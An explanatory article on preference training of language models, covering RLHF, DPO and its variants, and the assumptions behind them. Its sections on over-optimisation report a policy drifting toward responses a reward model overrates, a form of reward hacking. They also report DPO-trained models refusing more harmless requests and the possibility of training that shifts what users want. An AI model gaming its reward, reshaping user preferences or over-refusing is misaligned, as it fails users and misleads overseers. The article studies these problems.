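# Preference Alignment of Autoregressive Language Models When People's Preferences Differ and Change

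## What preference alignment means and what the standard argument assumes

Preference alignment means training a language model to give the responses that people prefer. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to write more responses like the chosen ones and fewer like the rejected ones. The technique was first used with simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it at OpenAI to models that summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests. After the release of ChatGPT, it became a normal stage in building a chat assistant.

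The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF fits a scoring model to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. Both methods depend on the same assumptions about people and about how a model produces text.

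### How an autoregressive model writes

An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the response so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the response, and the process repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response. Most modern language models work this way, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

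The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here π is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose someone asks how best to get to Oslo and the response has three tokens: "Fly", "direct" and the end token. If the model gives "Fly" a probability of 0.5, "direct" after "Fly" 0.4, and the end token after "Fly direct" 0.6, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Long responses have very small probabilities, so developers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.51 = −2.12).

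The probability of "direct" is 0.4 only after "Fly"; after "Go" it might be 0.05. Training can make a response more likely only by raising one or more of these factors. Raising "direct" from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the probability of "Fly direct" to 0.24. Raising "Fly" from 0.5 to 1 does too, but it also doubles the probability of every other response that starts with "Fly", including the bad ones. A person who approves of "Fly direct" has not said which factor should rise.

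### What imitation leaves undone

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model with random settings learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that every token counts equally, whatever the quality of the passage it comes from. The resulting model continues text. In Lambert's example, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. Internet text also contains insults, falsehoods and private details, and a model that imitates it well will reproduce those too. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, therefore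 calls the pretraining objective misaligned.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers pay people to write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the work of Ouyang and colleagues) and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The model then answers questions instead of continuing them. But it is still imitating, which Stiennon and colleagues say causes three problems. The training objective treats inventing a fact as the same kind of error as picking a different synonym. It also rewards copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text in training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

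Nobody has a good formula for the quality of a response. ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, has been criticised for tracking human judgement badly. Lambert says that comparisons are collected because it is effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in a single reward function. Comparisons work well partly because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A comparison also shows the model a response to avoid, which a demonstration does not.

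Training on comparisons worked well in early experiments. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate as those who had. For mathematics and code, developers have since added a training stage that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. They still rely mainly on comparisons where no answer key exists, such as for tone or how much to explain.

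All these figures count which responses labelers chose. They show that the training produces responses people choose, but concluding that those responses serve people requires further assumptions.

### Preference, intent, utility and reward

The literature uses terms for the aim of training loosely, although a single case is enough to show that they differ in meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as following the user's intent, though they train on labelers' preferences.

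A traveller in Madrid asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday. The assistant offers two responses. In the confident one, it gives only a €94 fare through Frankfurt. In the cautious one, it asks how much time the traveller wants for changing planes. The traveller picks the confident response, which seems to show that it is better, and books the flight. The connection turns out to allow 35 minutes, and the traveller misses it and buys another ticket at the airport.

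The traveller's pick is a comparison, and a comparison is evidence of a preference, which is a disposition to favour one response or outcome over another. The economic theory of revealed preference holds that people's choices show what they prefer and even how strongly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning adopted this theory. But this traveller prefers a definite answer to a question, and would also much rather reach Oslo than not. The pick is evidence of the first preference but little evidence of the second.

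Intent is what the traveller is trying to do, which is to be in Oslo on Friday without spending much. But the traveller asked only about the price. The case is hard because the confident response is true, since €94 is the lowest fare, and it follows the instruction and pleases the user. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between an assistant that does what a person instructs, one that does what the person intends, and one that satisfies the preferences their behaviour reveals. Gabriel warns against following instructions literally with the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An assistant could also aim to satisfy the traveller's informed preference, which is what they would have wanted had they known about the 35 minutes.

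Utility is how good a response is for one person, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For this traveller, the confident response had a utility of perhaps 0.1. If the first plane had landed early, the response would have saved the traveller some money and had a utility of 0.9. Suppose the cautious response would have led to a €121 fare with a comfortable stop, worth 0.8. If travellers miss the Frankfurt connection four times in ten, the confident response has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. This is lower than 0.8, so the confident response is worse advice even though it turns out better on most Fridays.

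The traveller picks it because, after reading a confident answer, they take the connection for granted and expect 0.9. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by treating a rating at the end of a conversation as a reflection of the utility the user expects, an expectation the response has helped to form. Its experiments with simulated shoppers measured utility and satisfaction separately. For utility, a purchase that lacked a required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction was measured on a five-point scale.

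Reward is the number that a training method gives a response. If most people who see this pair pick the confident response, a reward model might give it 1.7 and the cautious one 0.4. These numbers are estimates fitted to comparisons, not anyone's utility. The traveller who missed the plane and another who caught it picked the same response, so they contribute the same evidence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could encode any of Gabriel's targets, depending on how developers learn it. If they fit it to choices made on sight, it encodes what people choose on sight.

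### The six premises

Developers want to conclude that a model trained on comparisons serves its users' preferences. Their reasoning, which can be called the standard argument, is seldom written out, but it has six premises and goes roughly as follows. Comparisons show what people prefer (1), and people are alike enough for one reward function to summarise all their preferences (2). Scoring whole responses with that function teaches the model which words to choose (3), so the model gives the responses people prefer. Those responses accomplish what people want done (4). This remains true when the public uses the model, because preferences have not changed in the meantime (5) and the model has not changed them (6).

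1. People's choices reveal their preferences. If they do not, the model learns whatever else drove the choices, such as haste or a weakness for long answers, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.
2. One score for a whole response is enough to teach each word choice. If it is not, training can strengthen words that merely happened to stand in a good response and weaken sound ones that stood in a bad response.
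3. The response people prefer is the one that serves their purpose. If it is not, a model can please its users more and more while helping them less.
4. One reward function describes everyone. If it does not, the fitted reward is a blend that may suit nobody in particular, and somebody has to decide how much each person's preferences count.
5. Preferences stay as they were when developers recorded them. If they change, the model goes on serving what people wanted on the day of collection.
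6. The model does not itself change them. If it does, training can raise the score by altering what people want, and their approval stops being an independent check on the model.

The premises can fail separately. The traveller in Madrid really did prefer the confident response, so in that story premise 1 holds and premise 3 fails. With a hurried labeler who clicks on whichever response appears on the left, premise 1 would fail and premise 3 would hold.

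Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a related list of four theses, which they call preferentist: people behave roughly as if maximising a utility function; rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They doubt that preferences are the right target, and would instead align an assistant with standards that fit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. The six premises of the standard argument take preferences as the target and concern only whether training reaches it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) begins its list with a more basic assumption, that human preferences exist.

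Many alignment papers rely on such premises. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024, chosen from the most cited papers that build on four founding works in the field. Of these, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the model should follow. Annotators also judged that 53% treated values as static, but that figure is shaky because pairs of annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper worked from preferences or from principles.

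Researchers can rely on a premise without believing it. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a single reward model to all their labelers' comparisons, even though they wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They reported that their labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and suggested training models that could be conditioned on different groups' preferences.

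## From recorded comparisons to a trained model

RLHF and DPO start from the same data and aim at the same trained model. Each record in the data holds a prompt *x*, the response a person chose ($y_w$, for "winner") and the response that person rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). DPO comes from rearranging the equations of RLHF, so the derivation of RLHF comes first.

### From choices to rewards

A record of choices contains no scores. Developers get scores out of it by assuming a rule that connects the two, nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, the chance that someone chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

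$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. In the Madrid example, the rewards were 1.7 for the confident response and 0.4 for the cautious one. With a difference of 1.3, the predicted share of people who pick the confident response is 79%. Rewards of 11.7 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

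The formula assumes a single *r* for everybody, which is premise 4 of the standard argument. It also rules out cycles, in which most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Real choices contain such cycles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

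$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over all records. With the rewards above, a traveller who picks the confident response adds 0.24 to the loss and one who picks the cautious response adds 1.54. If 80 people in 100 pick the confident response, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If all 100 pick it, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and no finite difference is the best one. This becomes a problem for DPO.

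### The objective and its optimum

The policy should now write responses with high rewards, but without straying far from the reference model. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

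The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It is large when the trained model often writes responses that the reference model rarely writes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to the ones people compared, and without the penalty, the trained model can end up giving only one high-reward response to each prompt.

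This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the total that makes the results add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

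$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
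| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the table. The optimum scores 1.03 on the objective. The unchanged reference model scores 0.70, and a model that always writes C scores 0.39, because a penalty of 1.61 is subtracted from its reward of 2.

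As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to C. People choose B over A 73% of the time, but B's probability also falls, from 0.30 to 0.29 and then to 0.16, because C is better still. At any β, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, so the optimum only reweights responses the reference model could already write.

### Approaching the optimum by sampling

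With three responses, Z(x) is easy to compute by hand. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over, so developers approach the optimum by trial and error.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the traditional way to do this. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each score, which builds the KL penalty into the reward. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers it for tokens that led to worse ones. The gap between the result and the expectation is the advantage, *A*. The expectation comes from a value function, or critic, which is a second network that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response.

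The samples come from the policy as it was before the update, so they are a poor guide to a policy that has since moved far away. PPO therefore limits each step. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from raising a good token's probability, or lowering a bad token's, by more than 20%. The limit ε applies to one update, while β controls the total distance from the reference model.

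The critic is the awkward part. Usually only the last token of a response receives a reward, which makes the critic hard to train, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). It is also typically as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* responses, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

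$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective. Some developers omit the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools and takes its rewards from a program that checks answers. These rewards don't depend on a network's predictions about unfamiliar responses, so one of the two reasons for the penalty is much weaker. The other reason, the risk that the model collapses onto a few responses, still applies.

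### Removing the reward model

RLHF requires a reward model, a policy, a reference model and often a critic, and the policy has to write new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this. They took the equation for the reward from the proof above:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For response C at β = 1, this gives log(0.53/0.2) + log 2.79 = 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, which is its reward. The equation looks useless for a real model because nobody can compute Z(x). But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a person's choice in terms of the policy alone. Let *h* be the amount by which training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one:

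$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Then the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. The policy serves as its own reward model, and training it is an ordinary classification problem.

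The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the policy, shows how each record acts on the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and the factor σ(−βh) sets the pair's weight in the update. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so *h* is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. Once βh reaches 2, the weight is 0.12 and the pair has little further effect. If the policy ranks the pair wrongly and βh is −2, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did and matched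 or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

The DPO formula uses the exact probability of a given response. An autoregressive model computes it as the product of token probabilities, all of which come from one pass over the text. The reference model's probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once before training and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill in many positions over several passes. They can reach the same text by a great many paths, so its total probability is not a single product of token probabilities, and a developer applying DPO to these models has to use estimates instead of exact values.

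### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

Identity preference optimization (IPO) changes how training treats comparisons on which people seem to agree completely. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that RLHF and DPO both maximise the average of log(q/(1−q)) minus the KL penalty, where *q* is the probability that people choose a response over an alternative. The logarithm rises without limit as *q* approaches 1. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 0.41, while raising *q* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by 2.31.

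Most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the recorded agreement is always 100%, even where only 80% of people would have made that choice. An infinite difference in reward fits such data best. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. This is less of a problem for RLHF in practice, because its reward model fits the data imperfectly and outputs finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the policy, and that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

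IPO replaces log(q/(1−q)) with *q* itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss is a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.1 the target for *h* is 5, so the chosen response should become about 148 times more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss rises again when *h* exceeds 5, whereas the DPO loss always falls as *h* grows.

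Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to use judgements of single responses as good or bad, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. A single response has no rejected partner to measure it against, so they borrowed an idea from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If *s* = log(π/π_ref) for the response in question and *z* is the reference point, the losses are

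$$w_{\text{good}}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(s - z)\big)\big] \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{bad}}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - s)\big)\big]$$

for good and bad responses. The weights let a developer compensate when one label is rarer or make bad responses count for more. The reference point is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, calculated cheaply by matching prompts with responses to other prompts. If training raises *s* crudely, by changing the model's behaviour everywhere, *z* rises as well and cancels the gain.

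The KTO loss flattens out at both ends, so examples that the model already handles very well or very badly have almost no effect on training. This keeps the model from learning mislabelled examples, but it can also keep it from learning difficult examples that are labelled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the examples labelled as good and still got better results with KTO than with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

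SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, changes the quantity used as the reward. DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, but the trained model generates responses without the reference model. Suppose the chosen response rises from 0.01 to 0.03 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.05. This is clear progress by DPO's measure, with *h* = 1.79, although the model still writes the rejected response more often. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

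SimPO uses that average directly, with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{c}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{c}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, *c* is a scaling constant, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Dividing by length also counters a bias connected with long responses. SimPO has no KL penalty, so it relies on small training steps and varied data to keep the model from drifting.

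Meng and colleagues trained the same models with each method. The table gives the percentage of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, favoured the trained model's answer over its own, after a correction for answer length. The base model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on public data, and the instruct model was an off-the-shelf assistant.

| Method | Reference model needed | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct |
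|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | yes | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| IPO | yes | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| KTO | yes | 13.1 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | no | 21.5 | 32.1 |

IPO and KTO both do worse than DPO here, even though IPO has the better theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues got the opposite result for KTO. In their tests, a Mistral-based model solved 53.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. They conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. In each of these papers, the researchers also test a method they invented, and small changes in settings can reverse a ranking. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

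### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximises its scores will move towards responses it overrates. The three-response example can show this. Suppose C deserves a reward of 0.3, and the reward model gives it 2 by mistake. As β falls, the policy moves further from the reference model:

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
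| Average fitted reward | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Average deserved reward | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The policy improves at first because it stops producing A, which is a bad response. Later it also stops producing B, the best response, and ends up worse than the reference model. The fitted reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was still improving. Raheja and Pochhi describe this rise and fall in quality as typical.

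Bai and colleagues measured the effect at Anthropic in 2022, in an experiment that Lambert recounts. They split a set of comparisons in half and fitted one reward model to each half. Then they trained a policy on the scores of one reward model and used the other only for testing. Up to about 150,000 training samples, higher training scores came with higher test scores. After that, the training scores kept rising, but the test scores no longer rose with them.

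This test can detect only errors specific to one half of the data. If labelers in both halves favoured confident answers such as the €94 fare, both reward models would learn to favour them, and the two scores would rise together. The policy may therefore stop improving for its users before the curves separate.

Severe cases are obvious because the model repeats itself, switches languages or fills its answers with special characters. Developers can reduce the problem by raising β, stopping training early or averaging several reward models. Lambert considers it unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. DPO also has this problem because the policy's implicit reward is fitted to limited data too.

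### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can also fail by making the chosen response less likely than it was before training. The loss depends only on *h*, which can grow even when the chosen response's probability falls. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10. Raising the chosen one to 0.20 and cutting the rejected one to 0.02 gives *h* = log 10. Cutting the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005 gives the same *h* and therefore the same loss. In the second case, 0.145 of probability has moved to other responses, which nobody compared.

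IPO has the same limitation. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio of the two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its reference value.

Researchers call the effect likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that the likelihood of the chosen responses fell markedly when they used DPO to train Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on comparisons about safety.

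Displacement seems to arise partly from similarity between the two responses. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), recent work links it to pairs whose chosen and rejected responses the model represents in similar ways. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. One training step that made a chosen response more likely also made paraphrases of it more likely, although they were not in the data. Responses share the network's parameters, so changing the probability of one also changes the probability of similar ones. By the same logic, lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a chosen response that closely resembles it.

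It is less clear how much harm this does. A fall in probability can be correct, as it was for response B, which lost probability to a better response. For long answers, the exact wording of the chosen response hardly matters, so little is lost if probability moves to a good paraphrase. But the loss function does nothing to direct probability there. Lambert reports a suggestion that it goes to behaviour the training data never covered, and adds that the practical effect is not well understood.

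Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained models from eight families and found that DPO made them much safer against malicious prompts but lowered the quality of their answers and made them refuse more harmless requests. On Llama 3.1, quality collapsed at β = 0.01, and raising β did not reliably keep the model closer to the reference. These side effects appeared together with displacement, which gives some reason for concern but does not prove that displacement caused them. Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty that pulls the probability of each response separately towards its reference value. It stopped most of the decline, and with it a larger β did keep the model closer to the reference. A simpler remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

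### Stored comparisons and fresh samples

PPO and GRPO train on responses the current policy has just generated, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO normally train on a fixed dataset. This distinction may matter more than the differences between their formulas.

Suppose a policy starts to favour a bad response that appears in no stored comparison. DPO never trains on this response, so nothing in the data directly lowers its probability. Under PPO, the policy will soon generate the response, the reward model will score it, and training will correct the policy if the score is low. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem about the coverage needed to guarantee reaching the optimum. Methods that use stored data need comparisons that cover everything any policy might write, while methods that sample responses during training need coverage only of what the optimal policy would write.

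The advantage of sampling new responses depends on the reward model, which was trained on stored comparisons. The policy produces responses unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model may score them incorrectly. Sampling protects the policy from gaps in the comparisons only if the reward model correctly scores responses that the comparisons don't cover.

Sampling text during training also takes a lot of compute, and poor samples can make training unstable (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). Stored responses take less compute to use and can come from a stronger model, but the policy then learns from text it would rarely generate.

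Lambert summarises several controlled comparisons in which reinforcement learning came out slightly ahead of DPO. Chu and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Lambert also describes, found a much larger difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. They trained models to follow instructions through city streets using compass directions, then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitating stored solutions cut it to 1.3%. Unlike DPO, imitation doesn't train on rejected responses, so this is only indirect evidence about DPO.

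Many developers now combine the approaches. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model or a judge compares them, and DPO trains on the result before the cycle repeats. Meng and colleagues did one round of this for their instruct models, sampling five responses per prompt and keeping the best and worst according to a scoring model. Evidence is mixed on how much of the data must come from the current policy. Tülu 3, a 2024 report on an open model, found that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a very small one. This also worked well, which supports the idea that a clear difference in quality between the responses matters more than which model generated them.

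### How current models combine these methods

Ouyang and colleagues used each method once, starting with supervised fine-tuning, then fitting a reward model using 33,000 prompts and running PPO on 31,000. The leading labs no longer publish their full training recipes, but there are documented recipes for several open models, and Lambert's textbook covers how recipes changed up to September 2026.

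Tülu 3's developers first fine-tuned the model on about a million examples, then trained it on about a million preference pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The preference stage did most to improve scores on chat benchmarks, and the last stage improved core skills such as mathematics.

DeepSeek R1, from 2025, reversed the emphasis. Its developers began with over 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the scores stopped improving. They used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned on these. They added reward models for general preferences only in the final stage, alongside more checkable problems.

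The optimum derived above applies to both kinds of reward. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4. Unlike the other kind of reward, a checker's reward doesn't depend on a theory of how people choose, so premises 1 and 4 aren't used to produce it. For tasks without checkable answers, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have another model grade the response against it. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback.

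In 2026, several developers began to make copies of a fine-tuned model, train each copy with reinforcement learning in one domain, and then combine these specialists into a final model. The final model writes its own responses and learns from the specialists' token probabilities, a technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on the modern version of this technique. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Training recipes still vary widely, and preference training is now one component among many.

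In most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives, a strong language model now picks the better response instead of a person. Such judges are known to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. The derivation is unchanged when developers train on these datasets, but the policy maximises a reward fitted to the judge's choices, which reflects people's preferences only as far as those choices do.

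## Whether people's comparisons show what they prefer

Premise 1 of the standard argument is that people's choices reveal their preferences. Survey researchers have long doubted a similar assumption. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared each person's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

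The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a different explanation for unstable answers. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. They presumably cared about the money, so the lack of an attitude doesn't explain the reversal. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when they are asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A different question about the same options can therefore produce the opposite preference.

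### Four things a recorded choice can be

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies this research to preference-training data and distinguishes four kinds of recorded judgement. The examples below come from two datasets in which people gave scores on a scale of about 100 points.

| Kind | What produced the judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no view and answered because the task required it | One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
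| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot | One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | One person scored a reply that only repeated the user's message 47 and 1 |
| Settled preference | The person already had a view, which survives rewording and delay | 89 of 100 people gave similar harm scores to two innocuous questions about Goldman Sachs executives |

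The reply about Kanye West can reasonably be seen as balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which view occurred to the person at the time. The greeting has no similar ambiguity that could explain its scores.

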